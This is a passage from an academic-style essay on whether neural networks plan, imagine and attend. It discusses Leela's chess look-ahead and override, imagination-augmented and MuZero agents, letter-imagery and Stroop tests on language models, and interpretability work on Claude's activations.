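They measured the preferences using the king-safety and threat formulas from Stockfish 8, an older chess program. For each layer, they averaged the change in each score over all legal moves, weighted by the probability the layer gave each move. For example, if a layer gives 60% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 40% to one that worsens it by 10, its preference for king safety is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8. The early and middle layers favoured attack, while the later ones increasingly favoured protecting the king and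 reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then steered the second-to-last layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats, and the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten ones and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Some of its success must therefore come from favouring aggressive moves, which chess puzzles tend to reward, rather than from recovering solutions it had already found.

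Even so, the steering can't have supplied the answers. The researchers calculated its direction from ordinary games and applied the same change to every square in every position, so it carried no information about which piece to sacrifice in a particular puzzle. When they steered at a much earlier layer, about three-quarters of the winning move's gain in log odds still came in the final layer. This suggests steering works mainly by weakening the override.

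The override is usually useful, since the full network plays far better than its second-to-last layer. On the general set, steering solved 519 puzzles the network had missed but failed 129 it had solved. The search used in training would not have taught the network these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move. Such positions had probably never come up in training, so the network applied a preference that works well in most games to positions where it fails.

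The network also estimates its chance of winning. In the forgotten puzzles this estimate averages 21.6%, and it rises to 75.6% after the winning move is played. So neither the network's choice of move nor its estimate indicates that the original position is winning, which makes it harder to say that the network "knows" the answer. But the low estimate may partly reflect how likely the network is to miss the winning move.

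### Does the network have the capacity?

One interpretation is that Leela can look ahead but sometimes fails to act on what it finds. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives this some support by distinguishing a general ability, such as the ability to hit a home run, from the ability to hit one on the next pitch. Leela has solved thousands of other puzzles with the help of look-ahead, which is evidence of a general ability that it doesn't lose by failing in one position.

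Harding and Sharadin also allow researchers to define success by a model's internal states. Leela succeeds in most forgotten puzzles if success means representing the winning line, but fails in all of them by definition if it means playing the winning move. Their main test, whether a model would reliably succeed if it "tried", is more difficult to apply because Leela receives only a position, with no instruction that could make it try harder. Steering could count as getting Leela to try, or as turning it into a different, bolder player.

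A second view is that Leela has a component of planning but not the capacity to plan, because something other than look-ahead settles its choice in a forgotten puzzle. This describes a particular forgotten move reasonably well but the whole network poorly, because the same look-ahead mechanism helps determine the choice in many solved puzzles. The view would fit a network whose last layers always overrode the look-ahead.

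The capacity could also be a matter of degree. Look-ahead can influence the probabilities even when it doesn't determine the move. In one forgotten mate in two, the winning move had a probability of 5.8%, and cutting the connection between the two destinations reduced it to 1.0%. But a single score for planning would combine how well the network looks ahead with how much the result affects its choice, and Leela's main problem in these puzzles is that the result has too little effect. It is more informative to say that the network has a general capacity to look ahead, but that this capacity has a limited range and isn't used to choose every move.

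### What the three positions make of it

Someone who judges Leela by its behaviour alone has no reason to say that it sees a mate it doesn't play. If we used Dennett's strategy and assumed that Leela saw the mate and wanted to win, we would predict the wrong move. We would predict better by treating it as a timid player that distrusts sacrifices. A dispositionalist could add that Leela finishes the winning line when someone else makes the first move, so it has some of the dispositions of a player who understands the position.

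Leela is an awkward case for anyone who thinks internal processing determines whether a move was planned and expects to find one decisive mechanism. Block's claim was about the processing that produces the behaviour, which in Leela includes the cautious final layers as well as the look-ahead. On his view, we can say that look-ahead helped to produce the move in many solved puzzles, but we can't call a forgotten move planned merely because a winning line was present in the middle of the network. Someone who studied only the look-ahead would also predict the wrong move in such cases.

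Those who combine both kinds of evidence can treat the override as interference, one of the auxiliary factors that Millière and Rathkopf say separate competence from performance. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that such an explanation has to be better than supposing the capacity is absent. In Leela's case, researchers have tested the explanation by weakening the suspected cause. This view accounts for most of the evidence, though it still has to allow for the puzzles that steering solved but no layer had solved.

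### Why the wrong moves alone couldn't settle it

Vilas and colleagues point out that a language model may fail to state a fact because it never learned the fact or because the question was badly worded, and that a mechanistic account should distinguish these causes. Similarly, a chess network may play a wrong move because it did not look ahead, did not look far enough, or found the winning line but overrode it.

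Suppose one network finds the winning line in 60% of puzzles and always plays it, while another finds it in 90% but plays it in only two-thirds of those. If neither ever wins by luck, both solve 60%, so their scores don't show that the first needs better look-ahead and the second needs less caution.

A more careful behavioural test could narrow the possibilities by using pairs of puzzles that depend on the same winning idea, where only one puzzle in each pair requires a sacrifice. If Leela failed mainly on the puzzles that require a sacrifice, caution would be a likely cause. But the network might instead look ahead less well in lines that begin with a sacrifice, and the moves it played wouldn't show whether it had found the winning move before choosing another.

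## Imagination: simulated futures and mental images

When Leela's network uses a possible future rook move to choose a knight move, it uses a representation of something that isn't on the board. Under the working definition, this is a modest kind of imagination. Mahadevan's *Imagination Machines* cites an equally broad definition, the capacity to "mentally transcend time, place, and/or circumstance". These definitions cover at least three abilities, each needing different evidence.

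Simulation is working out step by step what would happen if one did something. Supposition is taking something as true for the sake of argument. Sensory imagery is representing an absent thing roughly as one would perceive it, as when someone pictures the rooms of their house to count the windows. People often combine these, but they can also do one without the others. For example, nobody can picture the difference between a field with 1,000 sides and one with 1,001, but it is easy to suppose that a field has 1,000 sides and work out how many corners it has.

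The evidence for simulation is much the same as for planning. It consists of internal states that represent a series of future situations and affect what the system chooses. A system that supposes something should also work out what follows while keeping track of what is true. If we tell it to suppose that an open shop is shut, it should plan to go elsewhere but still say that the shop is really open. Psychologists call representations that are kept apart from reality in this way "secondary representations". Bastos and Krupenye, in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, credit them with supporting both pretence and the simulation of possible futures.

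Imagery is the hardest of the three to test because the claim that a system has mental images is about the format of its representations as well as their content. A mental picture of a house contains facts nobody has put into words, such as the number of windows. But a system could also work out that number from a detailed enough description, so a correct answer doesn't show whether it used a picture or a description.

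### Agents built to simulate

We know that some agents simulate possible futures, because their designers built them to. Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017) built one for Sokoban, described in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Before training the agent, they trained a separate network, the environment model, to predict the next image of the board and the reward after a given move.

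Suppose the agent is standing to the left of a box. Before each move, it runs one simulation, or rollout, for each available action. In the rollout for "right", the environment model takes the real picture of the board and generates a picture in which the agent and the box have each moved one square to the right. A small network, trained to imitate the agent's choices, picks the next action from this generated picture. The environment model then generates the next picture from the previous one, and the rollout continues this way for five steps. Another network processes the five pictures and predicted rewards, from last to first, and compresses them into a summary. The agent joins the summaries of all the rollouts, adds the output of an ordinary network that receives only the real board, and uses the result to choose one real move.

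This agent solved 85% of levels, while a standard network without the simulator solved less than 60% and a larger one solved 70%. With rollouts of 15 steps instead of five, the agent solved over 90%. Solving a level took about 50 moves, so even the longer rollouts covered only part of a solution. Weber and colleagues suggest that short rollouts help because they reveal mistakes the agent can't undo, such as pushing a box against a wall.

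Extra computation alone might have produced the improvement, a concern that also applied to the Sokoban network that did better with more computing time. Weber and colleagues tested this by training a version in which the environment model returned the same picture it had received. This agent had the same design and did the same amount of computation, but its predicted futures were all copies of the present. It did far worse, so the content of the predictions mattered.

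The predictions didn't have to be very good, however. In another experiment, the researchers used a poor environment model whose pictures had missing or duplicated objects after a few steps, and the agent did about as well as before. When they replaced the network that processes the rollouts with a fixed formula that adds up the predicted rewards, performance collapsed with the poor model. They conclude that the full agent can learn to ignore the later parts of a rollout, where errors accumulate. An agent may therefore generate a long imagined future but use only the beginning, and we can't tell how much it uses from the simulation alone.

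Other agents use simulation mainly for practice. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's influential 2018 work on world models advanced this approach, and a series of agents called Dreamer has taken it further. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, in which one network compresses video frames and another predicts the next compressed frames from the earlier ones and the agent's actions. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey since updated to cover Dreamer 4, the world model learned from 2,500 hours of video of people playing Minecraft. The agent first imitated those players, then improved by trial and error entirely inside the world model. According to the survey, this works because the world model is now accurate enough, whereas earlier versions of Dreamer needed to mix in real experience.

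An agent trained this way can then play without simulating anything, much as the agent that searches a maze overnight can look up its route the next day. The game-playing agent may have imagined during training and no longer need to.

### How much simulation helps at the moment of choice

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured the difference between these uses of simulation in MuZero, a DeepMind agent. MuZero turns what it observes into a list of numbers, and a learned model predicts how that list will change after each possible action. A search program uses the model to try out sequences of actions. MuZero uses the results to give its network better moves to imitate, to choose moves during training, and to choose moves after training.

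The researchers trained versions of MuZero that used search for only some of these purposes. They scored each on a scale where 0% is the performance of an untrained network and 100% is that of the full agent. These are the median scores across eight tasks, which included Sokoban, Go on a small board and several video games:

| What the agent uses full search for | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it looks one step ahead in training) | 46.7% |
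| Choosing moves in training | 66.7% |
| Giving the network moves to imitate | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing moves after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. After training, search made a large difference only in small-board Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging a jointed pendulum upright. It helped only slightly in Sokoban, which many researchers use to test planning. When trained agents ran up to 625 simulations per move, many more than usual, the median score was 4.7 percentage points below the baseline, perhaps because small errors in the learned model add up.

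Simulation is hard to recognise from performance, because in many tasks an agent that simulates before every move does hardly any better than one that simulated only in training. But switching off the search program doesn't guarantee that simulation has stopped. MuZero's network might have learned to look ahead in its own layers, as the Sokoban network of Guez and colleagues did, and this experiment would not have detected it.

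MuZero also shows that an agent can simulate without anything like imagery. It is trained so that the lists of numbers it predicts yield correct predictions of rewards, good moves and results, but those lists don't have to match what the board will look like. When Hamrick and colleagues trained a version that also had to reconstruct the pictures, its model became slightly more accurate, but the overall pattern of results stayed the same.

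### AlphaGo and the crow

In *Insightful artificial intelligence*, Halina (2021) asks whether AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, solves problems creatively by the standards psychologists apply to animals. She takes two requirements from that research, that the animal tries out a solution in its head before acting, which she calls mental scenario building, and that it draws on general knowledge of how things work.

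Halina argues that AlphaGo meets the first requirement. Starting from the real position, its search program follows a promising line of play, adds a new move and quickly plays out the rest of the game. It combines the outcome of this imagined game with a network's estimate of the new position, and uses the result to update its estimate for every move that led to that position. After many such games, it makes the move it has explored most often. AlphaGo can consider a move without playing it, reject it because it leads to a loss, and explore moves that its training doesn't recommend. Halina compares it to Dennett's "Popperian creatures", which test their hypotheses internally and so avoid the risks of trying them in the world.

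AlphaGo fails the second requirement because its model of the world covers only standard Go on a 19 by 19 board. In Tibetan Go, a player who occupies all four corners gets extra points. A human player can adapt to this rule at once, but AlphaGo has no way to account for it. Halina concludes that AlphaGo lacks the kind of insight that psychologists look for in animals, although it has changed how people think about Go.

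The second requirement seems right for insight but too strong for imagination. Someone who could imagine only Go positions would have a strange and narrow imagination, but they would still have one. AlphaGo simulates futures by any reasonable standard, and being able to do so only for Go limits how useful this ability is.

Halina's argument relies on AlphaGo's design, and it would have been much weaker if she had known only its moves. One of AlphaGo's networks, which suggests moves without any search, won 85% of its games against a strong amateur program, and an observer could easily have credited those wins to scenario building. Similarly, after another crow took the hooked wire that a crow called Betty needed to reach some food, Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, and researchers thought she might have worked out the solution in her head. Later studies found that crows of her species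 naturally make hooked tools. Betty may still have imagined the hook, but one clever solution was poor evidence of that once there was another plausible explanation.

### Hume's imagination in a neural network

The philosopher David Hume credited the imagination with many abilities, such as producing an example of a general idea or combining ideas into something new, but he admitted that he couldn't explain how it does this. Jerry Fodor, a critic of Hume's approach, listed abilities that a mind needs but that he thought learning from experience could not explain. Buckner argues in *The Debate over Deep Learning Needs More Imagination* that neural networks now show how a system could have some of these abilities without innate knowledge of particular subjects.

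Buckner's main example is the generative adversarial network, which produces realistic pictures. A network that recognises cats turns a detailed picture into an abstract code, discarding differences in pose, colour and size. A generative network does the reverse, starting from an abstract code and filling in plausible details, and can produce a convincing photograph of a cat that never existed. Changing the code in one direction can rotate the object, even to angles that were not in the training pictures, and combining codes can produce novelties such as a winged horse. Fodor's list also includes decisions based on simulated experience, for which Buckner cites the agent of Weber and colleagues.

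*Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025) raises two objections, the first being that generative networks solve a different problem from the one Fodor posed. Fodor wanted to know how having learned to associate bells with food makes the thought of a bell bring food to mind. A network that turns the idea of a bell into a picture of a bell doesn't explain this. The objection is fair, but it concerns Hume's theory of association more than imagery. The post accepts that picturing a bell on request is plausibly one form of imagination.

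The second objection is that image systems were bad at combining ideas. In one cited study, a widely used model was right over 92% of the time about a single coloured object, such as a red cube. With two coloured objects, its accuracy fell to around 30%, and it failed completely on new arrangements such as a cube behind a cylinder. In another study, people judged that only 22% of pictures from the image generator DALL-E 2 matched descriptions of how two things were related. These studies date from 2023 and 2024, so they are poor evidence about current systems, but they show that a system can produce a striking picture of a winged horse even if it is bad at working out how the parts of a description fit together.

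To count as imagining under the working definition, a system must also use the representation it produces. A generative network that outputs a picture of a cat does nothing further with it, and in this respect is more like a printer than a person picturing a cat. The Sokoban agent comes closer to imagining because it generates pictures for its own use, to help it choose its moves.

### Umbrellas made of letters

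When people are asked to imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left and attach a capital J to the bottom, many realise that they are picturing an umbrella. Psychologists introduced this kind of task in 1989, and many have thought that people can do it only by forming a mental picture.

McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, gave language models and 100 people 60 of these puzzles, including 48 they had written themselves that could not have been in the models' training data. The models received the instructions as text, while the people listened to recordings and weren't allowed to draw. Since a shape can reasonably look like more than one thing, the researchers and 376 other people rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer fitted the intended picture.

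People scored 2.85 on average. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 3.65, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3-Pro scored 3.35 and 3.31, all clearly better than people. McCarty and Morales say o3 also did clearly better, at 3.13, but that difference doesn't meet the stricter threshold they set to correct for multiple comparisons. Most of the other models, including all the open-weight ones, did worse than people.

They conclude that language may be enough to solve a task that supposedly needs pictures. Their two main reasons are that GPT-5's score rose from 2.04 at its lowest reasoning setting to 3.35 at its highest, and that o3 did worse, at 2.77, when it had to generate a picture at each step. But neither result is strong evidence about the format of the models' internal representations. Longer reasoning gives a model more computation as well as more words. The pictures came from an image generator that often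 makes mistakes when it combines shapes, so they may have misled o3, just as a bad sketch could mislead someone with a good visual imagination.

The models might have solved the puzzles in several ways. A model that learned only from text could reason from descriptions of what letters look like. A model that also learned from pictures could use visual information stored in a form closer to language than to a picture. Or a model could build something like a picture in its activations. McCarty and Morales consider all three and think the last is unlikely. They also suggest that a model might represent how the parts are arranged without representing what they look like. Some psychologists think people have separate abilities for representing spatial layout and visual appearance, partly because some patients with brain damage have lost conscious imagery but can still reason about space.

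Even in people, passing such a test is weak evidence of imagery. Between 1% and 4% of people report having no conscious mental images, a condition called aphantasia, yet they do almost as well as others on many tasks thought to require such images. They often say that they use words instead. Across the 100 people in this study, there was no sign that those with more vivid imagery did better on the letter task. One person who had the lowest possible score on a questionnaire about the vividness of mental images came fifth.

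Some psychologists reply that people with aphantasia may form images unconsciously. If so, the test might still detect imagery, but we would need something other than the questionnaire to identify people who lack it.

Asking a language model whether it pictured an umbrella wouldn't help much either, since its training text includes many people's descriptions of their mental images. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could notice and name a concept that the researcher had added to their activations. The best of them did so about 20% of the time, under the most favourable conditions.

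### Mental rotation when every answer takes the same time

A better test would look for signs of the process behind the answer. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether they were the same object seen from different angles. The larger the angle between the two views, the longer people took to answer, as if they were turning the object in their heads. This persuaded many psychologists that mental images behave somewhat like the things they represent.

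A transformer can't produce this pattern in the same way. It puts every token through the same number of layers, so a one-word answer takes about as long when the angle is 20 degrees as when it is 160. The lack of a delay therefore isn't evidence against rotation inside the network.

Other signs of rotation could still appear. If the model writes out its reasoning, the text might get longer as the angle increases, but this could also happen because people write more about large angles, or because the model is calculating coordinates one step at a time. If it answers at once, its errors might increase with the angle. That would be consistent with a gradual rotation that sometimes needs more layers than the model has, but large or unusual angles might also be rarer in the training data. Comparing 90 degrees with 70 could help distinguish these explanations. A 90-degree turn is larger but much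 more familiar, so a model that relies on familiarity should make fewer errors on it.

The most informative signs would be inside the network. Suppose a network has 60 layers and uses five to turn an object by 30 degrees. It would finish a 60-degree turn by layer 10 and a 180-degree turn by layer 30, but it would output both answers after layer 60. Researchers could train probes to read the object's orientation at each layer and see whether it passes through the intermediate angles. They could then add 30 degrees to the orientation partway through and check whether the final answer changes as if the object had turned 30 degrees too far. If it did, that would be good evidence of step-by-step rotation.

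A network that skipped the intermediate angles might still have imagery. The generative networks that Buckner describes can go straight from the code for one view to that for another and produce a detailed picture of the result. Requiring the intermediate angles would be the chauvinism that Millière and Rathkopf warn against, unless the question is whether the network rotates objects the way people do. A network that did pass through those angles might also be rotating only a set of coordinates, not an image. Rotation experiments therefore give better evidence about how a system transforms a representation than about whether the representation is like a picture.

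### Thinking about aquariums

In another experiment, Lindsey asked Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. He had already recorded the pattern of activations associated with that word. As the model wrote the sentence, he measured how closely its activations matched the pattern.

In Claude Opus 4.1, the match was clearly stronger when the model was told to think about aquariums than when it was told not to. Even when told not to, the model often represented the word more strongly than unrelated words. The results varied a good deal between sentences, and within a sentence the pattern appeared at some tokens and not at others. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction.

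Reading the word "aquariums" in the prompt might be enough to activate the pattern. To test this, Lindsey mentioned the word without asking the model to think about it, in sentences such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". The difference between the positive and negative versions was much smaller or disappeared. The instruction itself therefore had an effect, which is evidence that the model can adjust its activations when asked.

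The measured pattern shows that the concept of an aquarium is active, but this doesn't establish that the model imagined one. A person also has the concept in mind when reading the word, preparing to say it or trying to remember how to spell it. Lindsey thinks the effect probably relies on much the same machinery that the model would use to talk about aquariums. In the older Claude models, the pattern was still present in the final layer, as if the model were about to say the word. In Opus 4.1, it had faded by that layer, so it had practically no effect on the sentence. That makes it look more like a silent thought, but it also means the experiment gives no evidence that the model used the representation for anything.

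The "rabbit" features in the rhyming experiment were stronger evidence in this respect, because they represented a word that wasn't in the prompt and shaped the line that led to it. Researchers could also make an aquarium test more demanding by telling a model to imagine a tank with a red fish on the left and a blue one on the right, then to swap the fish while it copies out an unrelated sentence. If probes found the new arrangement in the activations on that sentence, and editing that representation changed the model's later answer about which fish was on the left, the model would have built and used a representation of a scene that nobody had described. This still wouldn't show whether the model represented the scene as a picture or as a list of facts.

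Research on animals has similar strengths and gaps. Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain–machine interface*, decoded activity in rats' hippocampus, which represents places, and connected it to a virtual reality arena. The rats could reach a goal, or move an object to one, by activating the representation of a place where they were not. Their institute, Janelia, announced the result as *Rats have an imagination, new research suggests*. That fits the working definition, since the rats used a representation of somewhere else to get what they wanted, though nobody knows whether they pictured the place. The evidence from the bonobo Kanzi was behavioural. In the procedure described in *A bonobo tracks imaginary juice*, a researcher pretended to pour juice into two empty cups, then pretended to empty one, and Kanzi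 pointed to the cup that should still have contained some. He might have thought the juice was real, but when offered real and pretend juice, he chose the real juice almost eight times in ten (Science News Explores, *A bonobo’s imaginary tea party hints that apes can pretend*). He also located a pretend grape in 68.9% of trials (Live Science, *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*). He followed what was true in the game without losing track of what was true outside it, as we would want from supposition. But Kanzi was only one bonobo, with unusual training in communicating with people, and the study tested whether he could follow a pretence that people had started, not whether he could invent one.

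## Attention: the transformer operation and the psychological capacity

The attention heads in a transformer, such as those that carry rhyme information from one line of verse to the next, got their name by analogy with human attention. The name is therefore not evidence that a model attends to anything in the psychological sense, just as the term "computer memory" is not evidence that computers recall the past as people do.

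### How an attention head works

For each token, a head computes three lists of numbers from the token's activations: a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query describes what information would be useful at this token, the key describes what the token can offer, and the value is the information itself. To update a token, the head multiplies its query entry by entry with the key of each token up to that point and adds up the results, which gives each of those tokens a score. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values. For all the tokens together, the formula is

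Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing too large when keys have many entries. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each of the results by their sum.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division. Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, a total of 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Real values are long lists, but if each were a single number, say 10, 20 and 30, the head would output

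0.67 × 10 + 0.24 × 20 + 0.09 × 30 = 14.2

The first token has the largest weight, but softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the other two still have some effect. If all three scores were equal, the head would take a plain average of the tokens without selecting any of them.

Because attention weights have to add up to 1, one token can get more weight only if others get less. If a relevant token scores 2 and four others score 0, the relevant one gets 65% of the weight. With 39 others scoring 0, it gets only 16%. Training can compensate for this apparent capacity limit by raising the relevant token's score, since a score of 4.3 would bring it back to 65%.

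Gong and Zhang, in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, suggest that this operation may explain why language models struggle with a memory test. The model sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter N places earlier, and it does worse as N increases. But *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) found that weaker models fail this test at least partly because they misunderstand the task.

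### What psychologists and philosophers mean by attention

The review *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) describes attention as the ability to "flexibly control limited computational resources". Lindsay adds that the connection between biological attention and the machine-learning tool isn't always clear. In her account, people attend selectively because they can't process everything at once. At a party, for example, they can follow only one conversation properly.

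The philosopher Wayne Wu bases his account on action instead. Someone at breakfast sees a cup, a spoon and a newspaper, and could do many things with each. To act at all, they have to connect one of these objects with one of the possible responses. For Wu, attending to the cup is selecting it to guide an action. Even a being with unlimited capacity would have to make this kind of selection in order to act.

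Christopher Mole, another philosopher, denies that attention is any particular process. On his "cognitive unison" account, someone does a task attentively if none of the mental resources they could use for it is busy with something else. A driver who is silently rehearsing an argument isn't fully attending to the road, even if their eyes pick out the signs well. *Virtuous Collective Attention* describes Sebastian Watzl's view that attending is arranging what is in one's mind into foreground and background.

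Others doubt that "attention" names one thing. Hommel and Colzato (2015) say in *Learning from history* that psychologists took more than a century to learn that attention consists of quite different functions, each with its own processes. Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019) titled a paper *No one knows what attention is*.

An attention head has something in common with most of these accounts but fully satisfies few of them:

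| Account | What attention involves | What an attention head does |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | Choosing what to process because there isn't room for everything | Divides a fixed total weight, while other heads process the same tokens at the same time |
| Selection for action (Wu) | Picking something out to guide what one does | Passes on information that may or may not affect the output |
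| Cognitive unison (Mole) | Having all the relevant resources serve one task | Performs one small operation, which can't amount to unison by itself |
| Priority (Watzl) | Putting some contents in the foreground | Ranks the tokens, though each head has its own ranking |
| Several functions (Hommel) | Different processes for different functions | Performs one kind of selection |

A taxonomy titled *Attention* distinguishes attention by a person from attention by some subsystem of the person. An attention head resembles the second kind at most. To tell whether the whole model attends, we need to know whether its current task controls which information it uses. *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes an image network with this control built in, so that a goal temporarily retunes the network. An ordinary language model has no separate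 controller. Its instructions are more tokens in the input, and it has to learn to select information according to them.

### Colour words, arrows and cues

In the Stroop task, people see colour words in coloured ink and have to name the ink. They are slower and make more mistakes when the word names a different colour. Response times reveal little about a transformer, so researchers compare its accuracy instead.

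Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 open-weight models a text version of the Stroop task, in which they had to report a colour label and ignore a colour word. The models were right 92.6% of the time when the label and word matched and 55.5% when they conflicted. People doing the original task scored 97.6% and 92.5%. In the conflicting cases, the models answered with the word 37.6% of the time, which accounts for about five-sixths of their errors there. People did so 4.2% of the time.

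The models were therefore not guessing. But the text version differs from the original, in which people face a conflict between reading a word and naming a colour they see. A model has to read both the label and the word, so the conflict is between two pieces of text, and the model could fail by losing track of which one the instructions asked for.

Flanker tasks require a response to the symbol in the middle of a row, whatever its neighbours are. In the version used by Hou and colleagues, conflicting neighbours raised the error rate by 12.5 percentage points for models and 5.9 for people, but the difference between the two increases could be due to chance. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) used strings of letters. Language models were almost perfect when all the letters called for the same response, but only 40% to 60% accurate when the neighbours called for a different one. With two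 possible responses, guessing would score about 50% and always following the neighbours would score zero, so the neighbours disrupted the models' answers without fully determining them.

Models that accept images can do a task closer to the original Stroop task. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, gave them lists of coloured words. Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* reports the results of the version published in 2026. When the words and colours didn't match, GPT-4o's accuracy was 91% on lists of five words, 57% on lists of ten and 15% on lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to 20 words but fell to 24% at 40. In lists that mixed matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched ones fell almost to zero. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 gave similar results, though their developers have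 since released newer models.

Cueing tasks test whether a cue can direct attention to a place before anything appears there. People usually respond faster when the cue is right. *An Active Inference Model of Covert and Overt Visual Attention* (2025) simulates this with a system that has a movable centre of attention. The researchers ran 200 trials for each combination of right or wrong cue and internal or external cue, and saw the centre shift when the cue was right. This shows that the design works as intended, but it provides little evidence about systems that weren't designed to have such a centre.

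### Limited attention or conflicting training?

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) attributes the human Stroop effect to practice, because people have read so much that they respond to the word before the colour. Models also get far more practice at reading than at naming colours. If practice is the whole explanation, a model that fails the Stroop task may have plenty of capacity to process both word and colour but still give the response it learned better.

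But practice doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) compared 43 models on both versions of the task, naming the colour and reading the word. All of them did worse when the word and colour conflicted, but 37 did about equally well on the two versions, and only four strongly favoured the text. If models always favoured the better-practised response, most of these should have read words much better than they named colours.

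The wording of the question matters too. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which models answered the deliberately ambiguous question "What color is the word in this image?" Most did much worse when the word and colour conflicted. In one model, Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, more specific wording changed the size of the effect but didn't remove it. A model that answers "red" when it sees RED in blue ink may have taken the question to mean which colour the word names. Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation for the long lists, since, according to the press release on EurekAlert!, recognising the structure of the task wasn't enough to perform it accurately.

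Patel and colleagues conclude that transformers lack executive control, the ability to suppress an automatic response. PsyPost's *Advanced AI models suffer a near total collapse on classic psychology test* quotes Patel describing executive control as one of three attention systems in people, along with alerting and orienting. The team's main evidence is that the models still did very well on long lists when the colours matched the words, and could read the words in any list almost perfectly.

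But a model can get every matching item right by reading the words, so neither result shows that it could name 40 colours in order without words to distract it. A list of 40 coloured squares would test that. If a model failed there too, its problem would be keeping track of many colours, and reading the words would be a sensible fallback, especially in a mixed list, where the word is sometimes the right answer. Accuracy near zero on the mismatched items shows that the models were reading the words, but it doesn't show why they did so.

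Even in people, the size of the Stroop effect is a doubtful measure of executive control. *Speed and Lateral Inhibition of Stimulus Processing Contribute to Individual Differences* found that the size of the effect correlated with the difference in timing between a brain response to colours and to words when people only looked at them. People who show a larger effect may simply process the word sooner relative to the colour.

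Conflict adaptation is a better sign of control. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that people do better on a mismatched item if the previous one was also mismatched, as though the first conflict had made them more careful. A fixed preference for reading wouldn't produce this effect. Researchers could also train two copies of a small model, one mostly on reading and the other mostly on naming colours. If practice explains the interference, words should disrupt colour naming in the first copy, and colours should disrupt reading in the second.

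Tests without a competing word give more direct evidence of a limit. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) asked people and models about pictures containing several objects. When the objects overlapped, people took longer but mostly kept their accuracy, while models became much less accurate. Giving each overlapping object its own colour helped the models but not the people. This suggests that models have trouble singling out one object after another unless they can refer to each by a description such as "the green one", a difficulty that practice at reading can't easily explain.

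### Do attention weights explain an output?

Attention weights may not answer these questions. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace's paper *Attention is not Explanation* challenged the assumption that a model is attending to the word a head gives most of its weight. They studied networks, older than today's language models, that used an attention layer to classify texts and answer questions. The weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words had influenced the output. For many individual texts, Jain and Wallace also found very different weights that led to almost the same prediction.

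Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation* that finding alternative weights for one text at a time doesn't show that a trained network could work that way in general. When they trained whole networks to use different weights, the results depended on the task. On some tasks equal weights did just as well as learned ones, so the learned weights could explain little about the output. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

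A token can have a high attention weight and still contribute nothing to the head's output. In the worked example, if the first token's value were 0 instead of 10, its weight would still be 0.67, but the whole output of 7.5 would come from the other two tokens. The head's output may also have no effect on later layers. To find out what a head does, researchers therefore now tend to ablate it or patch its activations, as they did with the chess network.

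### A global workspace in Claude

According to global workspace theory, most processing in the brain happens unconsciously in specialised systems. A small part of the information enters a shared workspace, where many systems can use it, and we can report it or reason with it only once it is there. The workspace has limited room, so information competes for entry, and attention affects what gets in.

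Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated the direction in the activations that, on average over 1,000 texts, makes the model more likely to write that token, immediately or later. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any moment. They call this part of the activations the J-space, and they can read it as a list of words or swap one word in it for another.

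The most relevant experiments for attention keep the text the same and change the task. In one, Claude read a passage of several lines and either continued it or said how many characters a line contained. Claude had to keep track of the line's length in both tasks, since continuing the passage meant breaking the line in the right place, but numbers appeared in the J-space only when it was asked for the length. In one passage, swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties in the J-space changed the answer from 46 to 65 but didn't move the line break. The pattern held across 11 passages.

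So the task determines whether the line's length enters the J-space, which affects what Claude can do with it. This is much better evidence of selection than a large attention weight, because it shows what controls the selection and what the selected information does.

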